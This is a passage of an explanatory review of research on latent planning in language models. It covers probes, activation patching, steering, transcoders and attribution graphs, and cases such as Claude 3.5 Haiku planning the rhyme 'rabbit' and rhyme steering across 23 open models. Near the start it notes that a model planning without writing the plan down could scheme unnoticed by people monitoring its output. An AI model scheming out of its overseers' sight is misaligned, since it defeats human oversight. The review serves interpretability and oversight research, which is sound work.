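# Reading a language model's plans for text it has not yet written

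## What counts as a plan inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and adding it to the text. Latent planning, or implicit planning, is the possibility that the model represents a word or topic well before writing it, and that this representation influences what it writes. Any such plan would consist of activations, the numbers the network computes while making each prediction. An explicit plan, by contrast, is text that the model writes out.

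In the best-known example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku was writing a couplet, and its activations represented the closing word "rabbit" before it wrote the second line. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that such cases are worth studying because a model that plans without writing the plan down could scheme unnoticed by people who monitor its output. Researchers can often find information about a later word somewhere in the network, but showing that the network uses this information takes a different kind of experiment.

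### How a plan can outlast a token

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, give the update rule. Without a normalisation step, it amounts to

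h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the output of attention, and m(ℓ) is the output of the MLP, a small network that works on each position separately. Because layers only add, what an early layer writes stays available to later ones unless something cancels it. After the last layer the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

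Attention is the part that moves information between positions. Each attention head computes a query vector for the current position, and a key vector and a value vector for this position and every earlier one. It compares the query with each key, converts the match scores into weights that sum to 1, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the current position's stream. If a head's query near the end of a poem's second line matches the key at the end of the first, the head can fetch the rhyme sound from there.

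A language model writes one token at a time, but it can keep a plan in the activations at earlier positions. Attention runs only backwards, so the activations at a position stay the same however long the text grows. The software stores the keys and values of all earlier positions, and attention uses them again at every new position. Suppose that a model, at the line break after the first line, computes that the second should end in "night". The next token may be "And", which doesn't indicate that ending, but the vector at the line break is still available to attention while the model computes the second word, the third and the eighth. This also makes experiments possible. When Hanna and Ameisen overwrite the activations at one position, every later step that attends to that position receives the overwritten values. Attention in layer 31 reads what earlier positions held after layer 30, so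 information that forms only in the upper layers at the line break can reach only the upper layers at later positions.

The same mechanism can make a plan unnecessary. The first line also stays readable, so a model could write most of the second line without planning its ending and look back for the rhyme sound only when it reached the last word. The couplet would rhyme with or without a plan. Sion (2026) makes the general point in *Before the Choice* that a correct choice does not identify the process behind it.

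### Forward and backward planning

In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues split planning into two stages. In forward planning, the model forms a representation at one position that encodes properties of a goal token at a later position. In backward planning, the model uses that representation to generate the tokens in between. For example, if a model is about to answer a question with "elephant", forming a representation of the elephant at the question mark is forward planning, and writing "an" rather than "a" because of that representation is backward planning. They call planning successful when the representation has a causal role in producing the goal token, and the intermediate tokens make that token more likely.

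Hanna and Ameisen define planning causally. In their sense, a model that has read n tokens plans only if it has a representation of some token or concept t that causes it to output t at position n + k. Here k must be greater than 1, since k = 1 would be ordinary next-token prediction. The representation must also cause the model to output a context that licenses t, meaning words after which t fits.

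A plan should require more than encoding future tokens, because encoding alone includes cases that nobody would call planning. Hanna and Ameisen mention a model that always outputs the same token, and another that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A classifier trained on either model's activations could probably predict many future tokens. Yet the second model doesn't need to represent 6 to write 2, because each number follows from the last.

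Their other counterexample does contain a cause. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the activations at "Texas" may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That satisfies the first condition, with k = 2. The word in between is "is", however, and a model can predict "is" without knowing the capital of anything. Unless the Austin representation helps to produce "is", there is no backward planning. (A related distinction separates pre-caching, which is computation for the sake of later tokens, from breadcrumbs, where work for the next token happens to help later ones too.)

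The second condition is arguably too strict. If a model chose its answer before writing a page of reasoning, that would be of interest even if the page would have read the same with a different answer. It seems best to treat the two conditions separately and ask which of them each experiment gives evidence for.

### Reading an activation

The simplest instrument is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while leaving the model itself unchanged. To find out whether the activation at a line break contains the coming rhyme word, they run the model on many first lines, save the vector h at the line break, note which word the model later put at the end of the second line, and fit the probe to predict the word from h. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, use the usual linear form

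p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here p holds a probability for each candidate word, W is a matrix with one row per candidate, and b is a list of offsets. Each row of W is a direction in activation space, and a candidate scores higher the further h extends along its row. If the probe does well on prompts it was not trained on, h contains the information in a form that a linear readout can extract.

A probe can succeed in several ways on information that the model itself does not use. Ma and Rui note that if the line break attends strongly to the rhyme word, its activation will accumulate information about the rhyme even when no later computation uses it. A probe may also rely on a correlated feature. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category, which may rely mainly on the identity of the word and get the category as a by-product. A probe for the topic of a coming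 sentence could similarly rely on a telling word in the prompt.

A probe may also reconstruct future text by doing part of the inference itself. In a deterministic model, the prompt fixes every activation, so an activation holds nothing about the future that the prompt did not already imply. Sion met this problem when probing for continuations that a model had not chosen in small symbolic worlds, because anyone who could identify the chosen candidate could work out the unchosen target by elimination. In a follow-up, Sion compared pairs of worlds in which elimination did not help, and decoding accuracy in the main condition was 0.521, compared with 0.5 for guessing (p = 0.18). Sion does not conclude that the model lacked representations of unchosen continuations, since the result shows only that this probe failed on these cases.

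Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a more direct check. It deletes the information a probe has found and measures how the model's behaviour changes. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), that work found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how important the information is for the task.

### Changing an activation

To intervene on a plan, one needs a direction to push in. A common choice is the difference of means,

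v = mean(h | A) − mean(h | B)

which subtracts the average activation over prompts of kind B from the average over prompts of kind A. Kind A might be first lines that rhyme with "pain", and kind B first lines that rhyme with "sick". Steering adds the direction to an activation during generation,

h → h + αv

where α sets the strength. Maar and colleagues scale the difference by 1.5 and add it at a single token near the end of the prompt. They argue that if this position held no representation relevant to the later rhyme, changing it could not change the rhyme in a predictable way. The restriction to one token strengthens the argument, because an effect that appears many words later has to travel there through attention. But a steering vector may also work by a route that the model seldom takes when left alone. Barez and colleagues accordingly treat successful steering as evidence of causal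 influence and decline to treat it as an explanation of the mechanism.

Activation patching uses an activation that the model produced by itself on another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the first and saves its activations, then runs the second while overwriting some of its activations with the saved ones, and looks at whether the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". In symbols, for prompts x and x′ at the same layer and position,

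h(x) ← h(x′)

Patching traces only what differs between the two prompts. Patching from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would locate where the model represents the prompt's language, and might not affect its recall of the city. To trace a rhyme plan, the two prompts should be first lines with different rhymes. Ma and Rui call a layer and position a "causally active planning site" when replacing the activation there substantially redirects the later output towards the other rhyme. They use the weaker term "planning-compatible representation" when the only evidence is that a probe decodes the coming word much better there than at other positions.

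Ablation removes something and puts nothing specific in its place. The crudest version, zero-ablation, sets the activation to zero,

h ← 0

and asks what the output loses. It can show that a behaviour depends on a component, though it does not show which of the many things encoded there mattered.

### A probe that succeeds and a patch that fails

A small invented model shows how these tools can disagree. The model has read a first line that ends in "light" or in "day", and it will end the second line in "night" or in "way". At the line break its activation consists of two numbers, (r, c). The first is +1 after "light" and −1 after "day", because an attention head copied the rhyme sound there. The second depends on punctuation and is always 0.2. The activation at the rhyme word itself contains a number w that takes the same values as r. When the model reaches the last word, it computes the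 logit of "night" minus the logit of "way" as

s = 4w + 0r

Suppose a probe trained on the line break scores "night" as 3r and "way" as −3r. After "light", it gives "night" a probability of e³/(e³ + e⁻³), or 0.998, and its predictions are always correct. If we run the "light" prompt but replace (1, 0.2) at the line break with (−1, 0.2) from the "day" run, the probe instead gives "way" a probability of 0.998. But s is still 4, so the model still gives "night" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 0.982. Steering with any multiple of the difference of means, (−2, 0), also leaves s unchanged. Patching w at the rhyme word changes s to −4 and lowers the probability of "night" to 0.018.

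A common measure of such effects, given by Barez and colleagues, is the change the patch produces divided by the full difference between the two unpatched runs. It equals (4 − 4)/(−4 − 4) = 0 at the line break and (−4 − 4)/(−4 − 4) = 1 at the rhyme word. The rhyme information reached the line break, but the model did not use it from there. Ma and Rui found much the same pattern in most of the models they tested on couplets.

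Patching an activation can also have no effect even when the model uses it. If the rule were s = 4 × max(w, r), the model would read the line break, but patching r alone in the "light" run would leave s at 4, because w would still be +1. Patching r = +1 from the "light" run into the "day" run would reveal the dependence by changing s from −4 to 4. Heimersheim and Nanda compare such arrangements to an OR gate. They stress that putting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the original was necessary, whereas putting a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Real models contain backup components that take over when researchers disable the usual one. In one study they cite, the backup compensated for about 0.7 of the lost effect, so the remaining effect was visible but much smaller.

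Hanna and Ameisen report a real case that resembles the first version of the invented model. They gave several models the opening sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduces a new animal. Following Dong and colleagues, they trained probes on the last token of the prompt to predict which of the four most common animals would appear. The probes' F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.6 to 0.7 for Llama-3 8B at every layer but the first. They then overwrote this token's activations, at all layers at once, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The output switched to the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases in every model, though Llama-3 8B responded somewhat more than the rest. In most cases the animal stayed the same. This result does not rule out a plan that the model spreads over several positions, but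 the continuations also gave little sign of backward planning. For example, one introduced "a small, curious fox", a description that would fit many other animals.

Low probe accuracy is also weak evidence that a model has no plan, because a model can use information that a probe recovers poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the tokens that cover the objects flipped predictions, although probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from those tokens, but patching them no longer affected the prediction.

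### Features, transcoders and attribution graphs

A probe finds only what its designer thought to look for. Another approach first breaks activations down into features, which are directions in activation space that each ideally respond to one recognisable concept. Single neurons work poorly as features because many respond to several unrelated things.

Hanna and Ameisen obtain features with transcoders. A transcoder is an auxiliary model that takes in what an MLP takes in and learns to predict what the MLP puts out, by way of a long vector z in which nearly all entries are zero:

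z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), predicted output = W_dec z + b_dec

The function f is a simple nonlinearity, and each entry of z is the strength of one feature. The transcoders used for the Qwen-3 models have 163,840 features per layer. To label a feature, researchers look at the texts on which it is most active and the tokens whose logits it raises. To intervene on it, they change its entry in z (for example, to zero), multiply the change by W_dec, and add the result to the MLP's output.

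An attribution graph, or feature circuit, maps how the features active on one prompt contributed to one another and to the output token. To build it, researchers replace every MLP with its transcoder and add a correction for the transcoder's error, so that the result reproduces the original model exactly on that prompt. They also hold fixed the attention weights and normalisation factors that the original model computed. The remaining connections between features are linear, so each has an exact value. If a feature has strength 3, and each unit adds 0.5 to the input of a second feature, the connection between them has a value of 1.5. A graph for a planned word would show a feature for that word at an earlier position, with connections to the word itself and, in backward planning, to the words before it.

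These exact values depend on the corrections and on the frozen attention. Barez and colleagues describe a test in which researchers completely replaced a model's activations with the reconstructions of a cross-layer transcoder, a variant whose features write to several later layers. The top prediction then matched the original model's on only about half of the test prompts. The model had 18 layers, and the figure may not hold for other models. Frozen attention is a particular drawback for studying plans, because a plan could work by directing attention, and a graph shows what moved from one position to another but not why attention went there. Hanna and Ameisen therefore check their graphs by intervening on the features.

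### Controls for interventions

An intervention can also change the output simply by disturbing the network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that the zero point is arbitrary and that setting activations to zero can push a model far outside its usual range of activations. Mean ablation and resample ablation disturb the network less. Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over a set of prompts, and resample ablation replaces it with the activation from another prompt. Both remove what varies across the prompts and keep what is common to them, such as general grammar processing. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) judges resampling to be probably the most principled choice, because every inserted activation is one that the network really produces.

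The effect of steering needs to be compared with the effect of a vector that has no particular meaning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) compares how often steering flips a model's yes-or-no answer when it is applied along a direction found by a probe and when it is applied along directions orthogonal to that one. The orthogonal vectors flipped many answers, and their flip rate generally levelled off at about 50%, as one would expect from a model so disturbed that it answers at random. A 50% flip rate along the probe direction would therefore not be evidence of a plan by itself. Only the excess over the orthogonal rate counts, and the probe direction flipped more answers than the orthogonal ones in every model.

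The equivalent control for features is to intervene on random ones. Whenever Hanna and Ameisen altered n features that seemed to represent a planned word, they also altered n random features active at the same position. Zeroing random features occasionally harmed performance, so a modest drop after zeroing the planning features would prove little. An improvement after multiplying the planning features is stronger evidence, because multiplying random features never improved performance.

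## Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before writing the line

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes a rhyming couplet. The prompt is the couplet's first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," followed by a line break. Taking the most likely token at each step, the model continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

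Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that the researchers found a plan although they had set out to show that the model has none. They had guessed that it writes word by word and considers the rhyme only at the end of the line. If so, the computation behind "rabbit" should consist of two parallel paths that meet at the last word, one favouring words that rhyme with "grab it" and one favouring words that make sense there.

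### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation by building an attribution graph backwards from the output "rabbit". Important parts of the computation happened at the line break, before the model had begun the second line.

The path starts at "it", the last word of the first line. Features active there feed a group of features for rhyming with "eet", "it" or "et". At the line break, the rhyme features feed features for whole words that could end the next line, including "rabbit" and "habit". Six words later, at "starving", these word features feed another group, which the researchers label "say rabbit" and which raises the logit of "rabbit". Because "grab it" and "rabbit" share more than their last syllable, the full graph also contains features for earlier sounds, such as a group for words that contain "ab".

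This description is much simpler than the graph behind it. The researchers removed nodes that contributed little and grouped features with related meanings by hand. They fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effect of any intervention, so they could not adjust the groups to suit the results. The labels can still be misleading. In the last layers, they found a feature that is active just before "rabbit" but lowers that word's logit and raises the logits of the fragments "ra" and "bit". They suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence but are unsure.

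An active "rabbit" feature at the line break may not be a plan either. The first line mentions a carrot, which could activate a feature for rabbits by association. The connections from the rhyme features are evidence against this, as is the presence of "habit", which has little to do with carrots. But so far the graph concerns only the last word, and it would look much the same if the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving" without regard to the ending and then used the stored candidate.

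Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a second graph, for the word "like", which comes three words before "rabbit". The same "rabbit" features at the line break appear in it. They promote a group of features that are normally active before phrases such as "like a". An animal is a natural thing to compare someone's hunger to, so a line that has to end in "rabbit" can get there by way of a comparison. This would be backward planning, because the representation of the last word helps to produce a word in between. (The same paper describes a second case of working backwards, from a hinted answer to a maths problem.)

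### Suppressing "rabbit" and injecting "green"

The researchers then tested the hypotheses from the graphs on Haiku itself. They usually suppressed a group of features by setting it to a negative multiple of its original value. This is stronger than ablation because it pushes the model away from a concept as well as deleting it. To inject a concept, they switched on features they had found on another prompt.

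In the first round, the researchers intervened at the line break and measured only the probability of the last word. They suppressed the planned words and the features for the rhyme, and injected other words and rhymes. These changes strongly affected which word came last, as expected from the graph. They then let the model rewrite the whole second line, drawing 500 samples for each intervention.

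When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) gives the ending as "a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme had changed to suit the new ending, with "a powerful" replacing "like a starving", although the researchers changed only the activations at the line break. If the intervention had only blocked "rabbit" at the last step, the model would have needed another rhyme to follow "like a starving", and "habit" does not fit there. Both words rhyme with "grab it", so a different rhyme sound can't explain the change. The model must have used something at the line break that distinguishes between words that share a rhyme.

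The injected feature represents "green" and was found as a planned word in a separate poem. It responds to the word in many contexts, including misspellings. With "rabbit" suppressed and "green" injected, Haiku wrote a sensible second line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. If Haiku chose its rhymes at the last word, it could have recovered the right sound there, because it could still attend to "grab it". An artificially strong signal might override a mechanism that would normally prevail, so this result is weaker evidence of the model's ordinary behaviour than the switch to "habit". The position of "green" is still informative, because a feature that simply made the model more likely to mention green things could have had its effect anywhere in the line, and here the word came last.

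Lindsey and colleagues repeated the steering at one token position after another, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting "green" each time. Only steering at the line break affected the last word. Suppression might be expected to work only there, because the features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active nowhere else. But that doesn't explain why injecting "green" elsewhere also had no effect, since "green" was not part of the model's plan at any position. The line break therefore comes close to what Ma and Rui call a causally active planning site, at least in this couplet.

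In the wider test, on a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected two planned words, "rabbit" and "green", and report that the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. If each word counts as one trial per poem, that is 35 of 50, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. Even the lower figure would be far above chance, because a line that should rhyme with "light" or "fall" would hardly ever end in "green" by accident. A general disturbance of the network would not explain the result either, since it might produce a bad line but would be unlikely to make that line end in the injected word.

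The printed examples show how the earlier words adapt to the injected rhyme. One poem begins with boxes of books, and its second line originally ended in "a bibliophile's might". With "green" injected, the shelves hold stories "vibrant and green". With "rabbit" injected, the stories make the pages "hop and bounce like a rabbit", where both verbs lead up to the animal. In a verse about a bot named Claude, the bot "tried to be helpful and green", which is grammatical but makes little sense. Sometimes only part of the line changes. A line about moonlight began with "Illuminating" both in the original and with "rabbit" injected, and changed only after that word.

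In another example, a poem about rain, the "rabbit" injection produced a line ending "like a timid hare". "Hare" is not the injected word, so either the researchers counted near-synonyms as successes or they included this line because the "green" version of the same poem had worked. Either way, the line suggests that the feature represents the word's meaning as well as its spelling. That would fit the comparison features in the graph for "like", which have more to do with what a rabbit is than with how the word sounds.

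Lindsey and colleagues also argue that Haiku is doing more than predicting its own future output, since it represents several possible endings and its behaviour changes when an intervention favours one of them. The first reason seems weak, because a forecast of the last word would also cover several candidates. The second reason separates a plan from a forecast, and the evidence for it is good for this couplet. In Hanna and Ameisen's terms, the representation at the line break causes the later word and helps to produce a context in which that word fits.

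### How far the case study reaches

The researchers present their case studies as existence proofs. They call them "undoubtedly a biased sample" because they chose examples on which their tools had worked. Attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other poems, the transcoder may have had no feature for the plan, or Haiku may not have planned. The paper doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, so the result doesn't show how often Haiku plans.

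Some features are probably missing, because even with 30 million features the cross-layer transcoder does not fully reconstruct Haiku's activations. The correction for its errors can influence the output, but nobody can interpret it. Freezing attention can also hide parts of the mechanism. In the paper's study of how Haiku finds the opposite of "small", the graph missed a crucial interaction that seems to have worked by changing where attention heads attended. The path from "it" to "rabbit" is therefore best taken as one of possibly several routes to the rhyme, especially as the researchers found parallel routes on almost every prompt they studied.

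The interventions also have a technical limit. When the researchers change a feature, they hold the activations below a chosen layer at values set by the intervention. Any agreement between the experiment and the graph within those layers is automatic, so it is not evidence for the graph. Effects on later layers and on the output could contradict the graph, so the team gives most weight to changes in what the model writes. Most of the evidence from the couplet is of this kind.

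Anthropic adds that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. Understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort, which helps explain why the detailed analysis covers one couplet. Because Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, outsiders can explore the graphs Anthropic put online but cannot repeat the interventions or try them on their own poems. Independent work has had to use open models. Maar and colleagues could redirect a rhyme in some of them by steering at the line break. Nainani and colleagues found no plan when they gave the carrot line to the much smaller Gemma-2-2B.

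### The same couplet in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic has since looked for planned rhymes in newer models with tools that do not need a transcoder. One is the natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English and then the English back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues tried it on the carrot couplet with Claude Opus 4.6 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

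The autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser V, receives an activation h and writes an explanation z. The second, the reconstructor R, reads only z and tries to recover h. Training adjusts both of them to reduce the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

which is the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstructed one. Nothing in this formula requires the explanation to be true or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first train both parts on summaries that another Claude model wrote of the text leading up to each activation, and they later penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far. The finished autoencoders account for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, where 0% would mean always guessing the average activation.

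At the line break after "grab it", the explanation mentions a rabbit several times as the likely subject or last word of the verse. It also mentions "habit". But it contains phrases that are not in the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the method, gives one of these, "Wearing my white jacket", as an example of the explanations' errors. Because of such errors, the researchers look for recurring themes and put little trust in single claims.

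A deeper problem with reading a plan this way is that the verbaliser could describe things the activation does not encode, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it has far more capacity than a linear probe to make its own inferences. It might work out from the words of the first line alone that a verse about grabbing a carrot will end with "rabbit", even if Opus had not yet chosen an ending.

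So the researchers edited the plan. They took the explanation at the line break and replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference

Δ = R(z_edited) − R(z_original)

and added it to the model's activation at that one token and layer:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The factor α is the length of the added vector relative to the activation h, so at α = 0.5 the added vector is half as long as h. At α = 0.5 and above, "rabbit" no longer appeared in the completions. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings and were about equally frequent. One edited line reads "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

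The result is less clear than the one for Haiku. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the steering worked roughly 50% of the time. Even when "rabbit" disappeared, fewer than 80% of the completions ended in "mouse" or "house", because some of the text had begun to degenerate. One line ended in "a mouse in a house of a cat", and another included a note that the humour was intentional. The edit also replaced carrots with cheese, so the vector may carry a general theme of mice as well as a planned ending. The printed line gives little evidence of backward planning, since "like a" was unchanged from the original and "ferocious" suits many animals better than a mouse.

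A more direct test failed on Opus. The researchers replaced the whole activation at the line break with the reconstruction from the edited explanation, rescaled to the original length, instead of adding a difference, but the model's behaviour did not change. They suggest that the plan may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be too poor. The first is possible because the autoencoder works at a middle-to-late layer. If "rabbit" was already present in earlier layers, it could still reach the rest of the line.

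On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same replacement consistently led to "mouse", provided that the autoencoder worked at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. This supports the original finding without relying on the transcoder or the hand-made groups of features, though both papers come from the same company and several people worked on both. In Opus 4.6, the activation at the line break seems able to influence the rhyme, but it is unclear how much of the plan the model normally keeps there.

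The method also requires too much compute for a large survey of poems in a frontier model. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation it explains. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, the main stage of training took a day and a half on sixteen high-end graphics processors.

### Swapping "fight" for "light"

A further tool, the Jacobian lens, appears in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026 and which mostly concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lens gives a list of words that an activation tends to make the model write, either immediately or later on. To build it, the researchers nudge the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t, and calculate how the final layer responds at that position and all later ones. They average these responses over many positions in a thousand ordinary texts:

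J_ℓ = mean of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here J_ℓ is a separate matrix for each layer, norm is the model's usual normalisation, and W_U is the matrix that converts the final residual stream into logits. The researchers do not fit the lens to poems, so it can't learn which second lines tend to follow which first lines, as a probe for rhyme words could. It also can't work out a likely ending by reasoning, as the verbaliser could.

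For the first line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, which the model then completed as "Prepared to face the coming fight." Each word has its own direction in the lens, and the researchers edited the plan by swapping the amounts of "fight" and "light" in the activation, leaving everything else unchanged. For instance, an activation with 3 units of "fight" and 0.5 of "light" would become one with 0.5 of "fight" and 3 of "light". After the swap, the model wrote "morning" instead of "coming" and ended the line with "light".

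"Fight" and "light" both rhyme with "night", so the swap changes the planned word but keeps the rhyme sound, as with "rabbit" and "habit". The change from "coming" to "morning" is also what backward planning should produce, since "coming" leads into "fight" and "morning" into "light". *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the paper, makes the stronger claim that swapping the planned word changes the whole line, but only the last two words change in the example printed in the paper.

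The swap took place at every token position, whereas Lindsey and colleagues changed only the line break. It therefore also acted at "the", where the model was choosing between "coming" and "morning". We can conclude that a representation of the last word shapes the word before it, but not that the model carried that representation forward from the start of the line. The lens did show "fight" at the start, but the swap was not tested at that position alone.

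The example is also a single couplet. The paper's systematic test of such swaps used 50 factual questions with an unspoken intermediate step, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" The swap redirected the answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5. This gives some reason to trust the method, but doesn't show how often it would work on rhymes. The basic lens covers only single-token words, so it would miss a planned rhyme that the model writes as several tokens.

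In a broader experiment that included poetry, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at each position over a range of layers, except those for any word the model was about to write. Sonnet 4.5 then wrote much worse sonnets than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, while its scores on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification barely changed. Translation and summarisation also got worse, so the loss of planned rhymes is only one possible reason for the worse sonnets.

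## Changing the rhyme in 23 open models

The evidence from Claude comes from a few dozen poems at most. Maar and colleagues wanted to know whether the finding holds more widely, and whether seeing it requires a cross-layer transcoder, which takes days to train on an expensive processor even for one modest-sized model. They instead used a steering vector and counts over many generated couplets. On Manifund, a website where donors fund small projects, the team budgeted about $600 for computing and later reported spending $600 to $800. Neel Nanda, a co-author who lightly supervised the project, commented on the site that it would not be groundbreaking, but he thought it was worth showing rigorously that very simple techniques could reproduce a result found with very elaborate ones.

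The simpler tools also change the question a little. Lindsey and colleagues found features for particular words, such as "rabbit" and "habit". Most of the new experiments concern rhyme families, sets of words that rhyme with one another. A model could settle on the sound "-ight" at the end of the first line and leave open whether to finish on "light", "night" or "bright". That would be a less specific plan than one to write "rabbit".

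### Ten rhymes and a thousand couplets for each

Maar and colleagues chose ten rhyme families and named each by a typical spelling: -ing, -air, -ip, -oat, -ird, -ee, -ight, -ake, -ow and -it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each family. The researchers used 85 of these to compute steering vectors and kept 20 for testing. They combined the families into 20 pairs, such as -oat and -ird. Each family was the rhyme to steer away from in two pairs and the rhyme to steer towards in two others. Each model wrote 50 second lines for every test line, which gives 1,000 couplets per family without steering and 1,000 per pair with steering.

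They checked the training lines by hand because mistakes in them would end up in the vector. In some families, a large share of the lines ended in the same word, so an average over them would reflect that word as much as the rhyme. For these families, the team threw out the whole training set and had Claude write five lines for each of 17 words.

The 23 models come from Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 series, Alibaba's Qwen3, and Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2. They range from 1 billion (1B) to 32 billion (32B) parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Almost all appear in both a base version, which has only learned to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow requests. Qwen3 32B appears only in its instruction-tuned version because no base version was openly available. The plan on Manifund had also listed Llama 3.3 70B, but the published experiments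 include no model above 32B.

### From "sing" to "light"

To steer from one family to another, the researchers use the difference between the two families' means, multiplied by 1.5. Each mean is taken over a family's 85 training lines. The paper's text calls these averages, but its printed formula has sums. The text must be correct, because sums would make the vector 85 times as long.

Suppose one number in the activation averages 0.4 after lines ending in -ing and 2.4 after lines ending in -ight. With a multiplier of 1.5, the corresponding entry of the steering vector is 1.5 × 2 = 3. Adding it to a typical -ing line gives 3.4, well past the -ight average. Maar and colleagues found that a multiplier of 1 often works too, but that 1.5 or 2 works more consistently. They suggest informally that the extra length makes up for imprecision in the estimated direction.

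They add the vector at one layer and one token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, and then let the model write the second line normally. For each model and pair, they compare all layers at both positions and keep the combination with the largest intended effect, so the published rates are best-case results.

One of their examples, from Gemma 2 9B, starts with the line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing". Without steering, the model continues "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering towards -ight, it writes "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The ending has changed as intended, and so have the words that lead up to it. "Where true joy will" needs a verb, and "light" would be an odd one, whereas "bathed in a golden" leads straight to it. (The pair -ing and -ight is not among the 20 in the main experiment, so this couplet is only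 an illustration.)

Using lists of the words in each rhyme family, the researchers first counted how many unsteered couplets ended in a word from the same family as the first line's last word. They then counted how many steered couplets ended in a word from the target family, even though the first line still ended in a word from the original one. The two rates were comparable in nearly all models, so a model that usually found a rhyme for "boat" could usually be steered to an ending such as "heard" instead. The steered rate was substantially lower in the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were also the models that rhymed least without steering.

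Steering also works with a vector that is not built by averaging. In one test on Gemma 2 9B, the team built the vector from two features of a sparse autoencoder, which, like a transcoder, describes activations with a small number of active features. One feature responds to words that rhyme with "deep" and the other to words that rhyme with "night". After a first line ending in "softly weep", steering with the difference between the two features produced an -ight ending in 832 of 1,000 attempts. One of the resulting lines was "For dreams that vanished in the lonely, darkest night". All 1,000 attempts used the same first line, so the test does not show how well these features would work on others.

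Changing the rhyme by steering does not quite show that a model has a plan. In every model, steering worked at the last word of the first line, usually in the lower layers, and that is the word the second line has to rhyme with. Suppose the vector makes the activation at "wing" resemble the activation at "light". A model that retrieves the rhyme sound only when it reaches the last word of the second line will then retrieve "-ight" and rhyme with that. It would produce the target rhyme just as often as a model that had planned it.

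The steered position may hold only the sound of the word the model has just read, although Maar and colleagues treat successful steering as evidence of forward planning. Successful steering at the line break would be harder to explain that way, but it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Of the models that Ma and Rui patched, only Gemma 3 27B relied on the line break. For most of the 23 models, the case for planning therefore depends on the words between the first line and the rhyme.

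### Removing the first line

The regeneration test checks whether those words already point towards the rhyme. The researchers take a second line that the model has written, delete its last word and the whole first line, and have the model complete what remains. In the example above, the model would receive only "Soaring above bathed in a golden". This input contains neither "wing" nor any sign that the line belongs to a rhyming couplet. If the model still tends to end the line with a word in -ight, the remaining words must favour that ending.

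This is evidence of backward planning. If a model used the rhyme only to choose the last word, ending the first line in "boat" rather than "bird" would not change the earlier words of the second line, except through what the line was about. With the first line removed, such a model should restore words from the intended rhyme family no more often than words from any other.

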